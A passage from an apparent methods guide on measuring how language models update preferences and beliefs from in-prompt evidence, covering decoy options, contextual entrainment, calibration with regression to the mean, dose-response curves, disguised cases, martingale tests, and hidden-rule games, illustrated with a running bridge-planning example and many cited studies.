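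Labels similar to an existing one had a more consistent effect. A label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from it and moved the log-odds by 0.10 towards the right answer. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer kept nearly all of its probability (64.0%, down from 65.6%), while the two versions of the wrong answer shared the rest. If the bridge experimenter offered both "lane closures" and "travel delays", the model might divide its traffic choices between them, and the target share would fall even if the model chose traffic just as often overall.

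When the extra labels came from unrelated fields, the distortion grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated the distortion, but the highest-scoring option was then right 8.7 points less often. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the added-option test on an open model and reports a shift in the same direction, but didn't control how similar the added options were.

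Jev only chooses labels, so these figures may not apply to chat models, where the effect could well be larger. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen3.5 4B, with the options listed in the prompt, as in most preference experiments. Adding one option typically changed its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. The options listed can also affect answers to questions about values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question on how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing that option, which had received almost no probability, might change the figures to 75% and 15%, lowering the odds between the two answers from 12:1 to 5:1.

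Adding an option can also make one of the original options look better. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs. For a nursing job, one applicant had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had six and three. The researchers then added a third applicant with two and five, who was worse than the first on both counts but worse than the second only on clinical decisions. Adding such an applicant made GPT-3.5 more likely to hire the first applicant in all six jobs, and GPT-4 in five. Warning the models about such decoys didn't remove the effect. Adding an applicant who was worse than both of the others on both counts made little difference.

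Those models are old, but newer systems may have the same weakness. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which decoys influenced what shopping agents chose. In the bridge experiment, a plan slightly worse than the low-traffic plan in every respect could raise the traffic share before the model reads any record. It is safer to make each plan the best on one consideration and equally good on the other three. The no-evidence run should also offer the same four plans as the main run, so that subtracting its results from the main run's removes at least the part of the menu's effect that the two runs share.

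### When mentioning a frame is enough

Like the engineering terms in a record, repeated mentions of traffic could influence the model by themselves. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call the underlying effect contextual entrainment, in which a model gives a higher probability to any token (a word or word fragment) that has already appeared in its prompt, even if the token has nothing to do with the question. When "Japan is in Asia" comes before an unfinished sentence about which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer. A single random word in the prompt, such as "Promotion", also becomes more likely. Such tokens usually start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100.

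Most random words remain unlikely even then. Frame names are a bigger concern because they are already plausible answers. If mentioning traffic only doubled its odds against each other frame, its share in the four-frame example would rise from 10% to 18%. The specific shift would be 9 points, because the formula can't remove an effect that applies to the target alone.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were less swayed by false statements but more swayed by random words. It compared seven models from one older family, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the question raised the logit of its wrong answer (the score that a model converts into a probability) by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. When the distractor was a random word, that word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest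 model and 1.97 in the largest. An increase of 1.97 multiplies the word's odds against an unaffected word by about seven.

For preferences, the most relevant evidence comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, who found the effect for whole sentences in 26 models and included opinion questions from the World Values Survey. Before asking how important family is, for example, they might insert someone's opinion on having immigrants as neighbours. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they checked whether the model still took the same side as it did without the insertion:

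| Side taken without the insertion | After a supporting opinion | After an opposing opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| Opposing | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Models kept their side 8.7 points more often when the inserted opinion was on the same side, even though it answered a different question. Many answers still changed sides when the inserted opinion agreed with them, so extra text of any kind seems to change answers. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, didn't reliably help with opinions. In larger models, the boost was smaller for the inserted sentence itself but larger for other sentences on similar topics.

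The experimenter can keep entrainment out of the specific shift by mentioning all four frames equally often. Mentioning each one at least once isn't enough, because models learn from text in which repeated words tend to recur. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. In the bridge record, each entry could rate every plan for safety, traffic, appearance and noise, in varying order, and then state which plan the client chose. Records for different targets would then contain the same words the same number of times and differ only in which plans the client chose.

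With open models, the experimenter can also suppress entrainment. Liu and Chu switched off 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. This roughly halved the effect on factual questions, but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when there was no inserted text. If a specific shift stayed the same size with those heads off, it would be hard to attribute to entrainment, provided the same heads also matter for questions about preferences, which Liu and Chu didn't test.

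## Calibrated target shares

Counterbalancing and distractor frames cancel the effect of the model's default without changing it, while calibration is meant to remove the default. The experimenter selects or adjusts cases until the target share without evidence reaches a set level, usually 50%. The bridge model judges by safety 80% of the time on average, but it might still be evenly split on some bridges.

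"Calibrated target shares" could also describe setting the evidence share at several levels without adjusting the cases. For example, 20%, 50% or 80% of the choices in a client's record could favour traffic. If the model learns from the records, the target share should rise with the evidence share. This procedure measures how the model responds to evidence but does not control where it starts, as calibration does.

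### Finding cases near 50%

Each answer is more informative when a model's starting share is near 50%. With a hundred answers, the standard error of the model's estimated log-odds is 0.20 if its share is 50% and 0.59 if it is 97%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the same principle to tests of ability by steering each model towards questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly.

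For the bridge experiment, calibration could work like this:

1. Write several times as many cases as the experiment needs, and ask the model about each one in ten separate conversations, without evidence.
2. Keep the cases in which it chooses the target four to six times.
3. Ask about these cases again in new conversations, and use only the new answers as the no-evidence run.
4. Show the model the evidence and measure the change from step 3.

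The experimenter could also adjust a case, perhaps by letting the less disruptive plan keep one more lane open, until the model seems evenly split. Step 3 is just as necessary in that case, because the experimenter stops adjusting when the result happens to look right.

### Why the kept cases need a second measurement

Step 3 is needed even though the pilot has already measured every case, because some cases pass the pilot by chance. Suppose the model judges a bridge by safety 80% of the time, and safety is the target. About 12% of the time, it will give four to six safety answers out of ten, and the experimenter will keep the bridge. Bridges kept this way average 57% in the pilot and return to 80% when the experimenter asks again. If the pilot share serves as the baseline, the model will seem to have gained 23 points even if it ignores the evidence.

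Statisticians call this regression to the mean. These bridges got through only because luck had lowered their share, and the luck doesn't repeat.

The damage depends on how common such bridges are. Suppose the model judges 900 bridges by safety 80% of the time and is evenly split on another 100. The pilot will keep about 108 of the 900 and 66 of the 100, so the model is not evenly split on most of the bridges kept. On average, it judges the kept bridges by safety 54% of the time in the pilot and 69% afterwards.

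The second measurement gives a baseline of 69%, and a model that ignores the evidence won't appear to move from it, though the cases are still not evenly split. If the experimenter uses the second measurement to drop more cases, the remaining ones need a third measurement. A longer pilot prevents most of this problem. With forty answers per bridge and the same 40% to 60% window, only 0.3% of the bridges with a true share of 80% would pass.

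The same rebound would look like a failure to learn if traffic were the target. Counterbalancing protects against both errors if every bridge appears with both kinds of record, because the rebound then raises the safety share by the same amount in each half.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) avoids sampling noise by reading each answer's probability directly from the model. This method requires access to those probabilities. It also works best when the model answers immediately, because any reasoning before the answer can vary between runs.

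*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in real data. It reanalyses a benchmark that runs coding agents on each task up to three times with "skills", which are folders of instructions for the task, and up to three times without. Among agent-task pairs where the agent scored at least 80% without skills, adding skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On runs that Zhang and Long had not used to select these pairs, the drop was 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

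Some of these effects are at least partly real. The combinations they picked because skills seemed to do harm lost 56.2 points on the runs used to pick them, and still lost 9.9 points on the other runs.

They also tested a rule that loads skills only where the agent scores below 80% without them. On the recorded runs, the rule seemed to improve the average score by 2.9 points over always loading skills, but on held-out runs it gained 0.1 points. The rule still seemed to gain 4.5 points when they randomly shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels, which removed any real effect.

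The shuffling test would work for preferences too. The experimenter randomly relabels each bridge's answers as "before" or "after" the evidence, then selects bridges again by their new "before" answers. Any average gain over many shuffles comes from the selection.

### Two kinds of 50%

A model that chooses safety in five of ten conversations may be undecided in each one, or it may confidently choose safety whenever the stronger plan comes first in the prompt and traffic whenever it comes second.

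Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a clear example of such a mixture. Six models played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the version where neither action had an advantage, the models trying to match chose each action about half the time overall. But with reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies each. The overall share was about 50% because Foster counterbalanced the order of the actions, not because the models were undecided.

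The average of such firm opposite answers barely moves when the model sees evidence, as with the old and busy bridges earlier. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had ignored the evidence.

The solution is to apply the 40% to 60% window to each order and wording separately, though few cases may meet it. In Foster's study, the three open models' shares without reasoning differed significantly between versions of the same prompt in 35 of 36 comparisons. With reasoning, models often give the same answer every time. When the prizes did favour one action, Gemma chose it in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompts. Asking such a model for a probability may be more practical, if a separate check shows that its stated probabilities match its choices.

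### Calibrated cases are unusual cases

Bridges on which the model is undecided differ from other bridges, in that the plans may be almost equally good or the description may be confusing. Evidence also moves a share by more percentage points when the share starts at 50%, so the results would exaggerate how many ordinary clients would get a different recommendation. Showing the same records with a random sample of bridges would reveal by how much the results exaggerate this.

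Undecided cases are also the most easily swayed by irrelevant details. With reasoning on, the order of the actions in Foster's game mattered mainly when the prizes gave the models no reason to prefer either action. Calibration therefore tends to select the cases most sensitive to order and wording, which makes counterbalancing more important.

Adding conflicting evidence to a case is another way to reach 50%, but it doesn't produce the same kind of even start. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models web documents on yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Models that began with one document for each side needed more evidence to change their answers than models that began with none. This could be reasonable, because a belief that already rests on evidence should move less, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

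Calibrated cases are also valid only for the model they were calibrated on, so each new model version needs a new pilot. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the most informative questions for a single model went from very easy to very hard during training. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of models question by question and found that accuracy mostly rose on questions where it was initially low and mostly fell where it was initially high. Regression to the mean could explain that pattern, but not the Llama pair's drop in physics or the Qwen pair's drop in law.

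### Varying the evidence share

Wu and colleagues varied the evidence share in training by diluting replies that expressed one belief with other replies. In a prompt, the experimenter can keep every record at ten choices and change only how many favour traffic. Plotting the model's responses against that number gives a dose-response curve, a term from medicine, where researchers use such graphs to check whether a larger dose of a drug has a larger effect.

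A curve can rule out explanations that a single record can't. If engineering vocabulary or extra text alone pushes the model towards safety, it should do so about equally at every evidence share, and the curve will be flat. The curve also separates the default from learning. An ideal observer's responses form a straight line in log-odds, whose height at five choices out of ten shows the default and whose slope shows the weight of the evidence. For the invented clients from earlier, who pick the plan that suits their priority 60% of the time, each choice that switches from safety to traffic should add 0.81 to the log-odds.

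But a rising curve doesn't prove that the model inferred anything about the client. A model may simply copy the proportion it was shown. Here are three models that all start with a 20% share for traffic:

| Choices for traffic | Ideal observer | Copies the proportion | Always picks the likelier frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 40% | 0% |
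| 6 of 10 | 36% | 60% | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The copying model learned the least, although its curve is the neatest. The model in the last column has the same beliefs as the ideal observer, but its answers show only whether it thinks the probability of traffic is above or below 50%.

That step is common. In another test, Foster told the models to choose one of two letters with a given probability, at nine levels from 1% to 99%. With reasoning on, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 960 replies. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already reported step-shaped responses in earlier models. When Foster gave the six models a tool that returned random numbers, their average errors fell from 15–19 points to 3 or less. A sudden jump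 in a dose-response curve may therefore come from how a model turns a belief into an answer rather than from a sudden change of belief.

### Telling copying from inference

Lengthening the record while keeping the proportion of choices the same can show whether a model is copying that proportion. If four of five choices favour traffic, the ideal observer's share is 46%. It rises to 74% for eight of ten and 97% for sixteen of twenty, because more choices in the same proportion are stronger evidence. A model that copies the proportion would stay at 80% throughout.

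Coin tosses are a poor choice for this test because copying the observed frequency gives almost the same answer as ideal updating. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, an ideal observer with a uniform prior expects heads with a probability of 74.5%, while copying gives 75%. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older open models on coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%. Neither pattern is exact copying, but the overshoot could come from a preference for the more likely answer.

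Their film task is more useful because the answer isn't in the record. The models received a user's ratings of anonymously labeled films, inferred which of four types the user was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but didn't reliably predict the rating better. Gemma had a similar difficulty turning beliefs into recommendations in the flight task.

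Before these tests, researchers had already questioned what models learn from examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the labels of examples with random ones barely hurt the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that the labels almost always affected predictions, but that models struggled to fully overcome preferences from their original training.

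In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fixed number of medical images with their diagnoses and varied how many were positive. The share of new images that the models called positive rose almost linearly with the number of positive examples. Xu and colleagues call this majority label bias, a pattern that Zhao and colleagues had already found in language models. The shift may be reasonable, since a doctor who has just seen many malignant lesions might expect more from the same clinic.

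The models could also track a separate proportion for each group of patients, not just the overall one. When the share of positive examples differed between two groups, the share of positive predictions did too, by up to 30 points between light and dark skin and about 10 between men and women in chest X-rays. The models were good at recognising skin tone but not at recognising sex from X-rays.

The bridge experiment could use the same idea. For example, a record could show the client choosing traffic on every busy bridge and safety on every old one, with equal numbers of each. The evidence share would be 50%, so a model that copies it would be evenly split between traffic and safety on the next busy bridge, while a model that has found the pattern would choose traffic.

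Counting the evidence can also be difficult. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers. The models changed between 63% and 68% of their answers when the documents were all different, and between 70% and 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document, even though the paraphrases added no new evidence. (With only one or two documents, different ones changed more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers.) In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), systems tended to favour the answer supported by more documents, even though both answers were correct. A client's record should therefore contain separate decisions, not several descriptions of the same one.

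The order of the choices can also change the effective dose. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave small open models 100 tosses of a coin that switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions were best fitted by a version of Bayes' rule that gives older tosses less and less weight. For a model that updates this way, eight traffic choices out of ten would have more influence if the two exceptions came first, so the experimenter should randomise the order at every evidence share.

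### Giving models the human starting belief

Gupta and colleagues found that the models overestimated the probability of heads before any tosses, and that this bias explained most of their later errors. Their updates were broadly correct. If the same were true of opinions, giving a model the right starting belief should fix most of its mistakes.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again. Six models simulated every participant, using a prompt that included the person's starting belief, familiarity with the topic, demographic details, personality scores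 and the same comments.

| Model | Average human rating minus model rating | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's final ratings leaned significantly in one direction after correcting for the number of tests. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the first column, so GPT-5 Mini had almost no lean even though its typical error was the second largest.

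In another run, the models had to guess each participant's starting belief from the other details. All six guessed too few extreme views, and their final ratings, which built on these guesses, differed systematically from the human ones. Pohl and colleagues also tested three of the models without the demographic and personality details, and removing these had no consistent effect.

The starting belief matters, but the comparison doesn't show that the models updated as people do. People often kept their original rating, so a program that just repeated it would also be right much of the time. Even when given the human starting beliefs, the models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Most of them gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones, and none of the six matched the human distribution of final ratings.

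The models also failed to predict which comments a participant found convincing. Their rankings had correlations of −0.04 to 0.02 with the human rankings, which is no better than random, though people disagreed about the comments and this limited how well any model could do.

Some models also reacted to the wording of the statement. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants lowered their support for universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement supported the policy, but by only 0.05 when it opposed it. People lowered their support by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively.

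Calibrating the bridge model in the same way, by stating a starting belief in the prompt, may not work. When Gupta and colleagues told models how often a coin landed heads, those without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure, and instruction-tuned models did only somewhat better. A run with the stated belief in the prompt but no evidence would show whether the model had adopted it.

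A simulation that starts out accurate may also become less accurate over several rounds. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", where errors can build up because each round starts from the beliefs the model produced in the last one. They tested only one round, so the size of the drift is unknown.

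## Unfamiliar names and invented cases

Calibration avoids a strong default by choosing cases where the default is weak. Experimenters can also hide whatever triggers the default by withholding the source of the evidence, replacing revealing names with neutral aliases, or inventing a domain that the model has never read about.

In the bridge experiment, the words "safety" and "traffic" probably trigger the default. The experimenter could rename them "varn" and "tesk", describe each plan only by its scores on the two, and show the record of a client who twice picked the plan with more varn. A model with no prior associations with "varn" should start at about 50%.

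Comparing the named and disguised versions estimates how much the default contributed. After seeing the record, an ideal observer assigns 90% to safety in the named version and 69% to varn in the disguised one, or 2.20 and 0.81 in log-odds. The difference, 1.39, is the log-odds of the 80% default.

This subtraction works only if the model gives the evidence the same weight, b, in both versions. If the strange words confuse the model and it gives the disguised record half its proper weight, it ends at 60% for varn, the difference grows to 1.79, and the experimenter wrongly estimates the default at 86%. Showing both kinds of record in each version would expose the problem, because the two-direction contrast measures b without the default.

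### One chemistry task in three versions

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 the same seven search problems in three versions. Each problem came from a table of finished experiments. One table lists how well a reaction worked under 1,728 combinations of ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), base, solvent, temperature and concentration. In each of ten rounds, the model picked three to ten combinations and saw their results.

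The default prompt named the reaction and every chemical. The alias prompt replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept descriptions of properties such as size and charge. The blind prompt removed all the chemistry, and the model had to find the best combination of words such as "Lamborghini", "birch" and "bird" for an unknown function. The underlying results were identical in all three versions.

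The researchers scored each run by how quickly it found good combinations, on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the best statistical program for that problem gets 1:

score = (model − random) / (best program − random)

More information was only weakly associated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.20). Compared with the blind prompt, chemical knowledge helped about as much as one extra round of experiments, but it may not have helped at all (confidence interval −0.21 to 2.58). Scores with the default and alias prompts were often similar, which suggests the models relied more on the descriptions than on the names.

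The average hides large differences between problems. With the default prompt, the models beat the best statistical program on two of them, the design of solar-cell molecules and of short peptides that clump together. On others they sometimes did worse than with the blind prompt. For the reaction with 1,728 combinations, the best ligand is the obscure CgMe-PPh, while chemists' usual strong choice for this class of reactions is X-Phos. A Google Scholar search pairing X-Phos with palladium returned 2,600 results, against 13 for CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 chose them this often:

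| Ligand | Default prompt | Blind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| X-Phos (famous) | 63.3% | 12.3% |
| CgMe-PPh (best) | 5.6% | 48.5% |

This looks a lot like an expertise prior, but familiarity from the training data would explain it equally well. Qwen3.5 showed a smaller version of the pattern, and the other three models showed no significant difference.

In a fifth of its runs with the default prompt, GPT-5.4 never mentioned the ligand CgMe-PPh, and bad results were not its reason for rejecting it. In the bridge experiment the experimenter supplies the record, but here the model chose its own experiments, so its default also determined what evidence it got.

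Even one name can create a default. In a protein problem, the alias prompt kept the real amino acids but left out the enzyme's name, TrpB, and the word "tryptophan". Before the models had seen any results, including the name raised the share of tryptophan in their choices from 4.8% to 6.5%. Favoring tryptophan was a bad guess, since it makes up only 0.2% of the amino acids in the best variants. Over the whole run the difference was no longer significant, so seeing results seems to have overridden most of this default.

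The comparison can also reveal memorised answers. In an eighth problem, about materials called perovskites, every model consistently included one of the three best candidates out of 192 in its first batch of three. Random picks would include one about 5% of the time. With aliases, the models no longer did this, and Akke and colleagues dropped the problem from their main results.

### Predicting the next update

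A model might do badly with the default prompt because it clings to its prior, or because it overreacts to the first few results. To tell these apart, Akke and colleagues used a property of rational beliefs that mathematicians call the martingale property. A rational agent can't predict from its present belief whether its next update will go up or down. If it expected the belief to rise, it should have raised it already. In symbols, where b(t) is the probability that the agent gives an option at time t:

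E[ b(t+1) | everything known at t ] = b(t)

For example, the ideal observer of the bridge client assigns safety a probability of 80% before seeing one more choice. It gives a 56% chance to the stronger plan, which would raise its belief in safety to 85.7%, and a 44% chance to the less disruptive plan, which would lower it to 72.7%. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is exactly 80%.

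*Martingale Score* (2025) turned the property into a test by regressing each update on the belief before it:

b(t+1) − b(t) = β₀ + β₁ × b(t) + error

The slope β₁ is zero for a rational agent. A positive slope means entrenchment, where beliefs that are already high tend to rise further. A negative slope means overreaction, where high beliefs tend to fall back because earlier evidence had pushed them too far.

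The second test, excess movement, comes from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. It compares how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty they removed. If p is the probability of each option, then:

movement m = sum over rounds and options of (new p − old p)²

uncertainty u = 1 − sum over options of p²

uncertainty reduction r = u at the start − u at the end

excess movement Z = average m − average r

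For a rational agent, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, so Z is zero. Suppose the bridge model's belief in safety goes from 80% to 50% and back to 80%. Its movement is 0.36, but it ends as uncertain as it started, so the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is also 0.36. A rational agent might do this once if the evidence pointed one way and then the other, but a model that does it regularly is overreacting, which makes Z positive, while entrenchment makes Z negative.

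Both tests require knowing the models' beliefs, but the models only proposed experiments, so Akke and colleagues estimated the beliefs in two ways. They had GPT-5 mini read each model's written reasoning and estimate how likely the model thought each option was to belong to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the models' choices. The two sets of estimates agreed fairly well (correlation 0.76).

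Errors in these estimates make even a rational agent look as if it overreacts. If the judge puts a belief too high in one round, its next estimate will probably be lower, a case of the regression to the mean that also distorts calibration. The researchers corrected the slope by using the belief from one round earlier, b(t−1), whose error is separate:

corrected slope = Cov( b(t+1) − b(t), b(t−1) ) / Cov( b(t), b(t−1) )

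They corrected excess movement by estimating the error from how often consecutive moves reversed each other and subtracting it. When they simulated a perfectly rational agent with noisy beliefs, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the uncorrected excess was 0.024. After correction, neither differed significantly from zero.

Even with the corrections, the models overreacted in every round, and by similar amounts with all three prompts. Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones, which suggests that the first results replaced most of the prior the models had drawn from their knowledge of chemistry. Igoe and colleagues' models also updated too much in a task with a similar mix of background knowledge and new results.

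According to Akke and colleagues, *Martingale Score* had found the opposite, entrenchment, when models reasoned repeatedly about topics such as forecasts and paper reviews. The results could differ because a model that only keeps thinking has no new data to overreact to. Noise is unlikely to explain the entrenchment, since it pushes the slope the other way.

When these tests are applied to preferences, a Bayesian with a wrong default can fail them. Suppose half of the bridge clients care about traffic, but an ideal observer starts every case 80% confident that the client cares about safety. After one choice, that confidence falls to 79.2% on average, so someone who knew the real mix of clients could predict the direction of the change. Some of the models' apparent overreaction might therefore have been a reasonable correction of wrong initial beliefs about chemicals. The blind prompt makes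 this less likely to explain all of the overreaction, which also occurred there even though a model has little reason to start with firm beliefs about Lamborghinis and birches.

Overreaction is also consistent with the case of the neglected ligand. The models gave too much weight to the results they saw and kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tried. When the researchers removed the list of past results and let the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored more.

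### Naming the experiment

Classic psychology experiments are in the training data together with their results, so a model that recognises one, for instance by its name, may default to the answer it associates with human participants. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by separately varying whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

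One of the experiments offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, and describes the outcomes either as gains or as losses. People choose the sure outcome more often when the text describes gains. Psychologists call this a framing effect, though only the wording changes, not the frame. The size of the effect is the share who choose the sure outcome with gains minus the share with losses, which is about 0.50 for people. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it was:

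| | Textbook scenario | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment unnamed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Experiment named | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The model may have learned that such experiments generally find a difference between gains and losses, and answered accordingly. It wasn't remembering the textbook result, because then the effect should have been weaker in the invented scenario. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.79 may be due more to the particular stories than to which kind they were.

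In the unnamed version, the model nearly always chose the sure outcome, so a ceiling could have hidden a real effect. But when the prompt also described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, both shares fell to around 50% and the human pattern still didn't appear (0.04 in the textbook scenario and −0.14 in the invented one).

Conformity followed a similar pattern. In a version of Asch's experiment, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never went along with them. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83% of the time with lines and 39% with invented symbols. It sometimes stated the right answer before saying it was following the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either version. But when the prompt also called the model cooperative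 and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time with lines and only 4% with symbols, so its conformity depended heavily on the familiar content.

Anchoring depended far more on whether the content was invented than on the name. Bose gave the model an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate. The number had no effect on questions about familiar facts, but when the quantity was invented, the model's estimate almost exactly matched the number. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the number was the only information available. The model showed no sunk-cost effect (continuing a bad project because of money already spent) under any condition.

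The anchoring result is a reason to be cautious about the bridge experiment with varn and tesk, because a model with no default will follow almost any cue. A strong response there doesn't show that the same evidence would move the model in a real case. The framing result is a reason not to tell a model that it is taking part in a study of preference revision. All of these results except the conformity result come from a single model, and Bose didn't test what happens when the prompt gives the wrong name.

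### Judging a source by its record

The simplest way to disguise a source is to remove its title. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), sources had only first names, such as Jack and Mary, and the model saw how each had answered five earlier questions. Bajaj and Tiganj's models, by contrast, saw labels such as "expert" but no track record.

In a first test, one of two sources was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained small models to use both the sources' track records and their new answers, then switched which source was right for the final question. A model that relied on the track records should do much worse after the switch. Qwen 2.5 3B, given only the sources' answers to maths questions, fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, while Llama 3.2 3B rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. When the models were also given the sources' reasoning, both lost only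 a few points. They had learned to judge the current answers and made little use of the track records.

When both sources were wrong on the final question, the two models' accuracy on the same answer-only questions fell to 5.4% and 13.5%. So the models did rely on other people's answers, but not on evidence about who had answered well.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model gets only the record and writes a summary of how reliable each source is. In the second, it gets the summary, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. The model therefore can't base its view of Jack on how convincing his latest answer sounds.

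With four sources, larger models became good at finding the reliable one. GPT-5 mini identified it 98.9% of the time on a broad knowledge test and 90.0% on a harder science test, where chance would give 25%. The records didn't include the correct answers, so a model had to work out which source had been right. Qwen3 4B found the reliable source 96.7% of the time on the first test but only 52.5% on the second, probably because it often couldn't tell which answers to the harder questions were correct.

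The reversal now had a large effect on some models. On the knowledge test, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 92.2% to 52.2%. GPT-5 mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, but it may still have learned whom to trust, because it gets 80.0% right with no sources and may have checked the answers itself. These tests had only 90 and 40 questions, so small differences mean little.

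An equivalent experiment for the bridge would present two advisers by first name, give each a record of predicting this client's choices, and swap their recommendations in half the runs. Giving the adviser with the worse record the title "structural engineer" would show how much evidence it takes to outweigh a title.

### Games with hidden rules

An experimenter can also invent a task in which the usual answer is wrong, instead of disguising a familiar one. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games whose rules players have to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. A model that follows its default will do badly, so experimenters can't mistake it for one that has learned the rules.

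Each agent played a game five or ten times. Learning gain was the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score (61.0) and gained 23.0 points, while Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain (25.2 points) and averaged 51.1. A ranking by score alone would mix what the models learned with how well they played from the start.

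One version of the agent forgot each attempt before the next, which made it a kind of no-evidence run. Without memory, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1. With a full history of past attempts, they gained 16.9 and 11.4 points respectively, so repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The agents might still have memorised which moves worked without understanding why. To find out, the researchers compared games that stayed the same with versions in which the characters, objects or layout changed on each attempt while the underlying rule didn't. The table gives the average improvement in points per attempt:

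| Model | Same game | Changing game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

About half of what the first three models seemed to learn didn't carry over. Some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu changed. A bridge experiment could use the same check by testing the model on new bridges and listing the plans in a different order from the record.

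People also played the games, and the best human scores came to 84.3, against 81.8 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. This comparison favours people, because the human figure takes the best of 21 to 30 players in each game, chosen by that same score, while the agents' figures average three runs.

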